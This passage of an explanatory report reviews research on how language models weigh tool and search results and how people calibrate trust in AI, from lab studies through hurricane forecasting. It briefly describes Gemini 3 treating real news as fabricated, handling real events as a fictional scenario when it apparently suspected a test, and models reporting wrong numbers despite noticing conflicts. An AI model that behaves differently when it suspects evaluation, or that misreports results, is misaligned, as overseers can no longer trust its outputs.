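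| Model | Stayed wrong despite correct evidence | Abandoned a right answer for false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 47% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 73% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 69% |

All seven models often made both errors, so none was simply too trusting or too sceptical. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 27% of cases when the evidence was correct and 60% when it was false. One possible reason for the gap is that GPT-4o wrote the false documents to contradict the truth outright, while real evidence may settle a claim only indirectly. These models are no longer among the best, and within the Llama 3 family the largest version handled both kinds of evidence much better than the smaller ones.

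Whether a model under-relies also depends on the task. Six of the models in Yang and colleagues' study were right 99.8% of the time when the code runner's output was correct, so they hardly ever ignored a correct result in plain arithmetic. The models in Xu and colleagues' study worked on longer problems, where the output may answer only one step and the model has done more reasoning that the output could contradict.

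Telling a model to be more sceptical can reduce over-trust but increase under-trust. Yang and colleagues instructed six models to compare search results with what they already knew. The share of false results the models adopted fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but their accuracy when the results were correct also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption less, to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy. In arithmetic, the same instruction cut adoption from 40.2% to 30.4%, again without lowering accuracy.

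Retraining was less successful. At best, it reduced a model's adoption of search results by 4.7 points, and the same model also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when the results were correct.

### What models say about algorithms and what they choose

A model's stated trust in a source is a poor predictor of what it will do. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, adapted two experiments on human algorithm aversion. They first asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm, from 1 to 100, on 27 tasks. Every model gave the human a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points.

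The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from each adviser, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one adviser. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human and the algorithm were each the better adviser in half of the trials, so a model that always bet on the better adviser would have chosen each equally often. The models chose the algorithm 69.9% of the time when the task was predicting students' performance. On heart disease, where the preference was weakest, they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%, and made no choice in the remaining trials. When both advisers were algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the labels probably caused the bias.

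Most of this had changed by January 2026, when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The new models usually bet on the better adviser and showed only a slight preference for algorithms. Their average trust ratings for the two advisers were close to equal, but all of the models rated the algorithm higher on more tasks than chance would explain. A finding about how one generation of models treats algorithms may therefore not hold for the next.

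### Disbelief of recent events

Models can also reject correct information because it describes events after their training data ends. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 and kept only those that a model got wrong from memory. Even with accurate evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed wrong on 73.6% of them and Phi-4 on 75.5%, while Llama 3 8B stayed wrong on only 2.7%. But every claim was true, so a model that accepted any claim accompanied by a document would have had a perfect score. False evidence also misled Llama 3 8B more often than the other models.

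In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed Google's Gemini 3 news articles and images to prove what year it was, and the model insisted that they were fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the Year*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it accepted the date once it could go online. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model editing a nonfiction newsletter about AI while treating the events as a fictional scenario in its reasoning.

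Some suspicion is reasonable, since users can invent articles and a model without internet access can't check them. But people use every model after its training data ends, often for a year or more, so a later date is to be expected and an unfamiliar event is weak evidence of a hoax.

A model may also fail to search because it wrongly treats its memory as up to date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on a set of dated facts fell to chance for those after the second quarter of 2021, though the model still reported knowing facts from as late as the first quarter of 2023. Its developer gives a later cutoff, December 2023. A system that searches only when the model reports a gap in its knowledge would miss many cases that need a search.

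Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* attributes ChatGPT's inconsistent answers about the US attack on Caracas in January 2026 to whether the model decided to search the web. Two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. When a model fails to search, the error is disuse of the tool, and making the model more willing to believe search results would not help.

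### Anthropic's guidance for Claude

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in *Claude's Constitution* how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They ask Claude to use judgment about tool results, documents, search results and the outputs of other models working for it. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", but should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. It should treat any instructions in this material as information, not commands, even when it trusts the content.

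The constitution's advice is a sensible starting point because it ties trust to the kind of source. But a programming tool that works perfectly can still return a wrong answer if the model gave it the wrong program. Xu and colleagues' remedy deals with that case, which the constitution's advice about faulty tools doesn't cover. The advice also leaves open what Claude should do once it has evidence of a fault. A reversed sign in a simple calculation is clear evidence, yet models in Yang and colleagues' study often noted a conflict and reported the wrong number anyway.

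Scepticism about unreliable websites has a similar limit. Yang and colleagues put false claims into ordinary search results, so a site's reputation did not help identify them. When they labelled results by source and told six models to consider the labels, the models adopted 72.2% of false results labelled Reuters and 72.0% of those labelled Reddit. None of the six was a Claude model, so Claude may rely more on such labels.

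Askell and colleagues offer the passage as an example of good judgment, which they generally prefer to strict rules. They accept that rules make more sense when mistakes would have severe consequences or when judgment may not be reliable enough. Many of the models in these tests had poor judgment about tools, which is a reason to add at least one rule, that a model should check a result in a second way when it conflicts with other evidence and tell the user if the conflict remains. Yang and colleagues' instruction to verify covers the first part of this rule, but the models that received it still adopted 70% of the false search results.

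## Trials of ways to correct users' trust

Telling AI models to be more sceptical of search results also made them less accurate when the results were correct. Attempts to correct people's trust can have the same side effect. A remedy should help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, not just make them accept more or fewer outputs overall.

Suppose a person and a machine disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one is right each time. Without any attempt to correct their trust, the person follows the machine half the time, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

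| Effect of the remedy | Follows the machine when it is right | Follows the machine when it is wrong | Correct answers if the machine is right on 60 | Correct answers if the machine is right on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| More acceptance | 80% | 80% | 56 | 44 |
| More doubt | 20% | 20% | 44 | 56 |
| Better discrimination | 65% | 35% | 65 | 65 |

Accepting the machine's output more often helps users if the machine is right in most of the disagreements, and harms them if it isn't. Doubting the machine more has the opposite effect. Users benefit in both cases from getting better at telling the machine's correct outputs from its errors, even though they follow it about as often as before.

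Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the two kinds of failure separately. They compare people's results with those of an ideal chooser that sees the case and both answers and picks the answer more likely to be right. They also calculate how well the ideal chooser would do if it had to follow the machine exactly as often as the people did. The reliance loss is the drop in the ideal chooser's performance under this restriction. The discrimination loss is the gap between the restricted chooser's performance and the people's.

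If an ideal chooser could get all 100 questions right with a machine that is right on 60, it would get 90 right when limited to following the machine 50 times. The person with no remedy gets 50 right with the same machine. So 10 points of that person's shortfall come from following the machine too rarely, and 40 come from following it on the wrong questions.

### Stating accuracy and confidence

A simple remedy for under-trust is to tell people how accurate the system is. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants did better when they saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw influential words highlighted. The reliance loss was similar in both groups, but the discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy figure. This is surprising because the figure was the same for every review. Perhaps a high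 figure led people to reject the AI's answer only on reviews they felt sure about.

That experiment was also an easy test for any remedy that increases acceptance, because people alone were right 51.1% of the time and the AI 87.0%, according to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). In Kovach and colleagues' age-guessing task, where the AI's lead was smaller, stating its accuracy barely changed how people used it. The stated accuracy must also apply to the user's task. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a score of 85% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, may mean little to an everyday user.

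A confidence score for each answer is more promising because it can differ between right and wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer law school admission test questions. About 100 people used each version of the display and learned after each question whether they were right. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Since they did better than the AI, they must have had some skill at choosing which of its answers to accept. But no group saw the AI's answers without the scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed.

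Telling people about a system's limitations has had modest effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Some participants first saw examples of high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions or both. Others also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's accuracy. Showing people the limitations changed how closely their ratings matched about half of these measures, and showing them only the examples had almost no effect.

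Ventura and colleagues found that the set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust matched accuracy, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Part of that difference comes from the measure itself, because the AI's accuracy differed between sets and the match would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

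People's calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases. They never found out which predictions were right. Jones and colleagues found that people respond to a system's record mainly when they see the correct answers.

### Explanations

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, seeing the AI's answer and confidence helped people, but adding explanations did not help them further. On beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time when the display also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would be expected if explanations mainly made people more likely to accept the AI's answer.

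Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with confidence scores alone. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also designed a display that gave the case for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence in its first was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting an answer improves accuracy only if the person then finds a better one. The display also didn't help people catch the mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

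Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law questions and found that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but that this did little harm. Most of the harm came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have helped very little. The main calculation compares people with an ideal chooser who has the benefit of hindsight, which exaggerates how much they could have improved. A more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

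Sources may help more than explanations because users can check them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones.

### Letting people adjust a forecast

Dietvorst's team found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its forecasts slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this again with 280 people, who predicted how many bicycles customers would hire in a given hour. Participants knew the time, the type of day and the weather, and that a model using the same information had an average error of 80 bikes.

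Some participants had to decide at the start whether to use the model's forecasts unchanged for all 20 predictions or to work without them. Others had the same choice but could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes. The rest saw every forecast and could change it as much as they liked.

| Rule | Chose to use the model | Average error in bikes |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 51.1% | 128.3 |
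| Changes of up to 50 bikes | 73.9% | 109.5 |
| Unlimited changes | No choice to make | 100.0 |

About half of the participants also saw graphs of how each factor affected the model's forecasts. The graphs made little difference. Of the people who had a choice, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. Average errors were slightly smaller with the graphs, but the difference could have been due to chance.

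Being able to adjust the forecasts clearly made people more willing to use the model. They chose before seeing any forecasts, so the result doesn't show whether they could tell good forecasts from bad ones. Errors fell because the model was much more accurate than the participants, and the option to adjust forecasts could also lead people to use a bad model.

Small adjustments don't seem to have reduced accuracy much. If people who worked without the model were equally inaccurate under both rules, the figures imply that those who used it with limited changes had an average error of about 85 bikes, close to the model's own 80. People who could make unlimited changes averaged 100. A company whose staff refuse to use a good model could therefore let them make limited adjustments without losing much accuracy.

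Sixty-eight participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues take this as evidence that people can find and correct the model's errors. Some probably did, but small random changes will also sometimes improve a set of 20 forecasts.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the photographs. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

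When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. The rate was 48% in the three groups that had to choose, wait or click before seeing the suggestion. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% in the first group and 27% in the other three, still well below the 49% for people with no AI.

Overall, though, people found the right ingredient about equally often, 56% of the time with immediate suggestions and 57% with the other designs. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so these averages imply that accuracy on its correct suggestions fell from about 72% to about 67%. People seem to have been better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones with the other designs, because their accuracy rose 19 points where the AI was wrong and fell about 5 where it was right. But correct suggestions were so much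 more common that the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The slower designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but these people trusted and liked them less than the immediate design. Another group saw an explanation, along with the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low, but did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

Making people give their own answer before they see the machine's advice is unlikely to correct under-trust by itself. In studies by Schemmer et al. and Kovach et al., all participants answered first, and many still ignored correct advice.

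### Withholding predictions that might mislead

Software can also try to separate right predictions from wrong ones for the user by hiding those that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 US clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. This condition can result from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease called COPD, or a combination of these.

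Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the AI gave a prediction for every condition. For the other 134, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced all of its wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the researchers had marked for hiding.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
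|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Before using the system, the clinicians had to confirm that a hidden prediction could be either positive or negative for the condition. Some may still have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still shown drew attention to other causes.

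Experience may reduce this problem. Among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher with AI than without it, compared with 2 points higher among those who had used one. The two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, and the researchers did not test whether the gap between them could be due to chance.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which favored the method. Software in real use would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and some wrong ones would stay on the screen. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the extra errors.

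### Lessons and warnings

Teaching people about an AI's weaknesses can make them reject its correct answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 students in their last year of high school in Estonia. All read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. A randomly chosen 19 also read about how it predicts text, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. This took them about three and a half minutes longer on average. The students then worked through eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong.

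| | Accepted correct solutions | Accepted wrong solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Introduction and lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

The lesson significantly increased rejection of correct solutions (p = 0.025) but did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong ones. If anything, the students who read it were worse at telling the two apart.

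Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson put students off ChatGPT in general, because that should have reduced their acceptance of wrong solutions too. But the study is too small to rule this out. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval for the change in acceptance of wrong solutions that runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. A fall of about 18 points, as happened with correct solutions, is well within that range. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also explain which kinds of task the model does reliably well.

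Longer or more specific teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images on Australian adults. People who saw either one were less inclined to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions (2.42 and 2.69 out of 5, against 3.12 in the control group) but just as inclined to ask lower-risk ones, so the effect was more selective than general distrust. However, the trial measured only what people intended to do, and ChatGPT is not necessarily likely to get a higher-risk question wrong.

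Telling users to be careful does very little. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked 131 people to classify shapes or judge whether pictures were real photographs. The advice was about 90% accurate for most of the task but much less accurate in the middle. The researchers told one group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. That group accepted 44.2% of wrong advice and 85.1% of correct advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for each person's unaided skill, the instructed group gained slightly less from correct advice, with no clear reduction in the harm from wrong advice.

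*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found a larger benefit in a task where people classified images by their share of dark and light cells. On images the AI got wrong, people made errors 32% of the time with a warning and 35% without one. In a second phase, the rates were 15% and 24%. But people with no AI made few errors on this task, so rejecting good advice would barely have raised their error rate. A warning that helps on this task could still do harm on tasks where people need the AI's help.

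Timing may also matter. Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction once, at the start. They note that a disclaimer did reduce over-reliance in Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), where it stayed on the screen throughout the experiment.

### How an assistant words its confidence

A disclaimer attached to every answer can't help a user decide which answers to trust. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions and says "I may be wrong" each time. As far as the user can tell, each answer is 80% likely to be right. Suppose instead that the assistant hedges on 25 questions, getting 10 right, and answers the other 75 plainly, getting 70 right. A plain answer is then 93% likely to be right and a hedged one 40%. A user who would be right on 60% of the hedged questions could accept the plain answers, answer the hedged questions without the assistant, and get 85 of the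 100 right.

It is less clear how constant hedging affects people over time. They might discount all the assistant's answers, including the sound ones, or they might stop noticing the hedges. The students' response to the ChatGPT lesson makes the first outcome plausible, but they were responding to something they had read beforehand rather than to the wording of the answers.

OpenAI reported in its 2023 system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks, that GPT-4 tended to hedge. Early studies suggested this could increase over-reliance because users came to trust the model's cautious approach. OpenAI also warned that users might pay less attention to hedges over time. The accompanying technical report showed that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before the final stages of training, but less closely afterwards.

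*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes a more recent experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to follow wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing. Such phrases can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the assistant uses them more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

Developers can check whether an AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy and correct it if it doesn't. If answers marked 95% are right 80% of the time, the display can show 80% instead. The AI that Bansal and colleagues used for reviews gave poorly calibrated scores, so they adjusted the scores using examples they had set aside. Users may also learn to make some of this correction themselves. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Li and Steyvers as evidence that people can learn from experience how far to trust an AI.

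### The average effect of remedies for algorithm aversion

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. If willingness to use an algorithm follows a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55 standard deviations, which would move the same person to about the 71st.

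These averages measure acceptance of algorithms, so they don't show whether people got better at spotting errors. Two of the remedies that Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Either could help a lot where people avoid an algorithm that outperforms them. But both could also make a poor algorithm more popular, so an organisation should first check that the algorithm is more accurate than the people it wants to persuade.

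## Keeping trust in line with a running record of performance

An organisation can find out whether a machine is more accurate than its staff by keeping a record of its own cases. Each entry needs the person's answer, the machine's answer, the final decision and what turned out to be true. After a few hundred cases, the record will show how often each is right when they disagree, and staff can use that figure instead of their impression of the machine.

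### What to record, and in what order

Staff should commit to an answer before they see the machine's, because seeing it can change what they think. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bondi and colleagues suggesting that people could do better on cases an AI passes to them if they knew it had passed the case on but didn't see its prediction.

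Someone should assign each case to a type before either answer comes in. Otherwise staff could label a case "unusual" after seeing the machine get it wrong, and the machine's record on ordinary cases would look better than it is.

The organisation then has to find out the right answers. It should randomly select cases to check, including some where the person and the machine agreed, since they can both be wrong. If it learns outcomes only after certain decisions, the selective labels problem will distort the record.

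Once an organization has recorded enough outcomes, it can set a default for each type of case, which is the answer that stands when the person and the machine disagree and the person has no specific reason to depart from it. Staff can still overrule the default, but they should write down why, such as knowing a fact that the machine didn't have.

### An example with 500 cases

Suppose a clinic's staff and a machine each judge whether 500 patients with a skin lesion need to see a specialist, and the clinic later learns the right answer for all of them. They disagree about 130 patients, and the machine is right about 90 of those, or 69%. Luck could account for part of that figure. The usual 95% interval for a share *p* of *n* disagreements is

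*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

which here gives 69% plus or minus 8 points, or roughly 61% to 77%. The whole range is above 50%, so if the clinic had to choose one default for every patient, it should choose the machine's answer. But it had also sorted the lesions into two types.

| Type of lesion | Cases | Disagreements | Machine right | 95% interval | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 400 | 100 | 78 (78%) | 70% to 86% | Machine's answer |
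| Unusual | 100 | 30 | 12 (40%) | 22% to 58% | Staff's answer, for now |
| All | 500 | 130 | 90 (69%) | 61% to 77% | |

Following the machine in every disagreement would give 90 right answers. Following it for common lesions and the staff for unusual ones would give 96 (78 + 18). The true gain may be smaller, because the clinic chose these defaults using the same cases it is scoring them on. The clinic should check the defaults against the next batch.

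The default for unusual lesions is provisional because the interval includes 50%. If the machine's true rate on these lesions is 40%, the clinic would need about 93 disagreements, three times as many as it has, before the whole interval fell below 50%.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a result by Donahue and colleagues that supports recording cases by type. A rule that combines a person's answer with a machine's using only the overall accuracy of each generally can't make the pair more accurate than the better of the two.

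The record can also show whether staff overrule the default wisely. Staff were right in 22 of the 100 disagreements about common lesions, so if they overruled the machine in 20 of these at random, they would be right four or five times. If 12 of the 20 overrides are right, staff can tell when the machine has failed, and their overrides raise the number of correct answers from 78 to 82. If only four are right, the overrides reduce it to 66.

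Once staff know that the machine's answer will usually stand, they may stop working out their own. The clinic should therefore keep asking for an independent answer on a random tenth of the common lesions. That would give 40 cases and about ten disagreements in every 500 patients, so collecting another 100 disagreements would take about 5,000 patients. A larger sample would take more staff time but reveal a change sooner.

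### Which measurement should count

To settle a disagreement with a machine, a person needs its accuracy on that kind of case rather than its overall accuracy. For a doctor who disagrees with the machine about an unusual lesion, that is the 40% figure.

A count of errors can also mislead if some errors are much worse than others. Suppose that in all 100 disagreements about common lesions, the staff wanted to refer the patient and the machine didn't. The machine's 22 errors are then missed referrals and the staff's 78 are unnecessary ones. If a missed referral is more than about 3.5 times as bad as an unnecessary one (78 ÷ 22), the default should be the staff's answer, even though the machine is right more often.

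When a machine works through many cases without review, the organisation needs to know how often it will get all of them right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right on about 97% of single tries. From the same answers, the researchers calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times. The best five averaged 85.8%.

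If errors were scattered at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models tested, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right. An organisation can catch some inconsistent answers by running the model twice and comparing its answers, but that won't catch an error the model makes every time.

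Two models with similar accuracy on single tries can differ much more in consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and Claude Opus 5.5 on 91.2%, but their scores for getting all 16 tries right were 92.4% and 63.0%. These rates don't apply directly to ordinary work, because the researchers selected questions that at least one model had got wrong.

The study also supports setting defaults by type of case. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models. But a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others in its group, so even within a narrowly defined type of case, no default will account for every error.

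### Measuring again when the model changes

A supplier can replace a model without its users doing anything. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash, among other models, while writing their questions. Before they ran the final tests, Google had retired the model and was redirecting requests to its successor.

Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. When researchers lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for getting all 16 answers right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on tasks involving images. An organisation that lowered the setting to save money might notice no difference in one type of work and a serious decline in another.

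Measuring again need not take much work. The clinic's staff gave their first answers without seeing the machine's, so those answers are still valid when the machine changes. The clinic can run the new version on the 500 stored cases and count the disagreements again before anyone relies on it. The new model's score will be too high if it was trained on those cases, so the clinic should keep them from the supplier. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for the same reason.

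### How the US National Hurricane Center does it

The US National Hurricane Center publishes one of the most thorough records of this kind. Its forecasters predict each storm's track and intensity (its highest sustained wind speed) every six hours, up to five days ahead. After each season, the center checks the official forecasts and those of its computer models against what the storms did. It scores them all on the same set of cases, so a model can't get a better score by forecasting only the storms that are easy to predict.

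In 2025 the center used AI-based models, including one from Google DeepMind, in live forecasting for the first time. The forecast errors below come from the *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026).

| Average error in 2025 | Official, 3 days ahead | DeepMind, 3 days ahead | Official, 5 days ahead | DeepMind, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track (nautical miles) | 81.4 | 66.5 | 168.5 | 173.1 |
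| Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | 52.6 | 45.3 | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic intensity (knots) | 14.6 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity (knots) | 10.5 | 12.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model did better than the official forecast on most tracks, but its errors on wind speed in the eastern Pacific were about 20% larger. A forecaster who gave the model the same weight for both would trust it too little on tracks or too much on winds. The European weather centre's AI model showed a sharper contrast. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), it predicted tracks well in 2025 but intensity worse than a simple estimate from past storms. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026, so its earlier record on intensity doesn't apply to the corrected version.

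Raw errors can also make forecasters look worse when the storms get harder. The center therefore calculates skill, which compares a forecast with a simple statistical baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

Official five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm intensity had an average error of 20.4 knots in 2025, compared with 13.6 over the previous five years. But the error of the baseline forecasts rose from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so the official error went from 32% below the baseline's to 46% below it. A clinic could similarly adjust for the difficulty of its cases by comparing its machine's performance with that of a simple rule each year.

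Unlike the clinic, the center has no record of what its forecasters would have predicted alone, because they see the models before they write the official forecast. It can tell whether the official forecast beat a model, but not how much the forecasters added. Dan Brown, a senior official at the center, told AFP that an algorithm doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). What forecasters learn from that data is the kind of private information that can justify overriding a model, but the record doesn't show how much it improves the forecast.

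### Whether the forecasters under-trusted DeepMind's model

Norcross (2026) writes in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of 2025, forecasters didn't know how much weight to give Google's hurricane model. Norcross, who had a small role in designing how Google presented the model to the public, says it did very well in tests on past storms and gained credibility as the season went on. By October, the National Hurricane Center was confident enough to forecast that Hurricane Melissa would reach land as a Category 5 storm, the strongest category. The center's earlier caution was reasonable because the model had no record in live use.

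By 2026 DeepMind's hurricane model had a record of performance, and the National Hurricane Center added it to some of the averages its forecasters consult. Local 10 reports that through 6 September the model's five-day track errors were still as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, while the two were about equally accurate on intensity.

One possible reason is how the National Hurricane Center combines models. Its *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists DeepMind's model as one of six in a simple average of track forecasts. When all six are available, each counts for one-sixth of the result, however good its record. The center also has averages that weight models by past performance, which comes closer to matching trust to a running record.

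The forecasters also gave up some accuracy on purpose. Local officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every six hours, so the center changes its forecast track gradually. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error for Hurricane Lowell, which struck Hawaii in September 2026, but its predictions kept shifting. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Part of the 30% gap may therefore come from keeping the forecast consistent and part from under-reliance, and average track error doesn't show how much each contributes.

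Publishing the figures at least lets outsiders check the center's staff's claims. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the official forecast is more accurate than any individual model. The 2025 tables show that this wasn't true of most track forecasts.

### Dividing the cases instead

An organisation can also avoid some of the problem by giving people and machines different work. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol recommend this for radiology, arguing that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three arrangements from their editorial. The AI can prepare the patient's background from medical records before the radiologist reads the scan. The radiologist can read the scan first, and the AI can then draft the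 report. Or the hospital can divide the cases, giving some to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both.

Dividing the cases between the AI and the radiologist reduces the need for trust the most, because a radiologist who never sees the AI's opinion can't wrongly reject it. When the AI summarizes the background, the radiologist still has to decide whether to believe the summary.

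*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested ways of dividing cases between people and an AI in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information and, to a lesser extent, because they underestimated the AI's accuracy. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. However, showing people the prediction added almost no benefit beyond that of automating the confident cases. This fits the X-ray experiment, where most cases were best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

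If these results hold elsewhere, an organisation could get most of the benefit of an accurate machine without changing anyone's opinion of it. The organisation would still need the performance record, because a manager has to decide how high the machine's confidence score must be before it handles cases alone. The sample of independent human answers also becomes more important, since nobody else checks those cases.

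Moehring suggested another approach in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Developers could train an AI to focus on information that the person isn't already using. Its output would then be closer to independent evidence, and people who treat it as independent would make a smaller mistake.

### Oversight rules and malpractice suits

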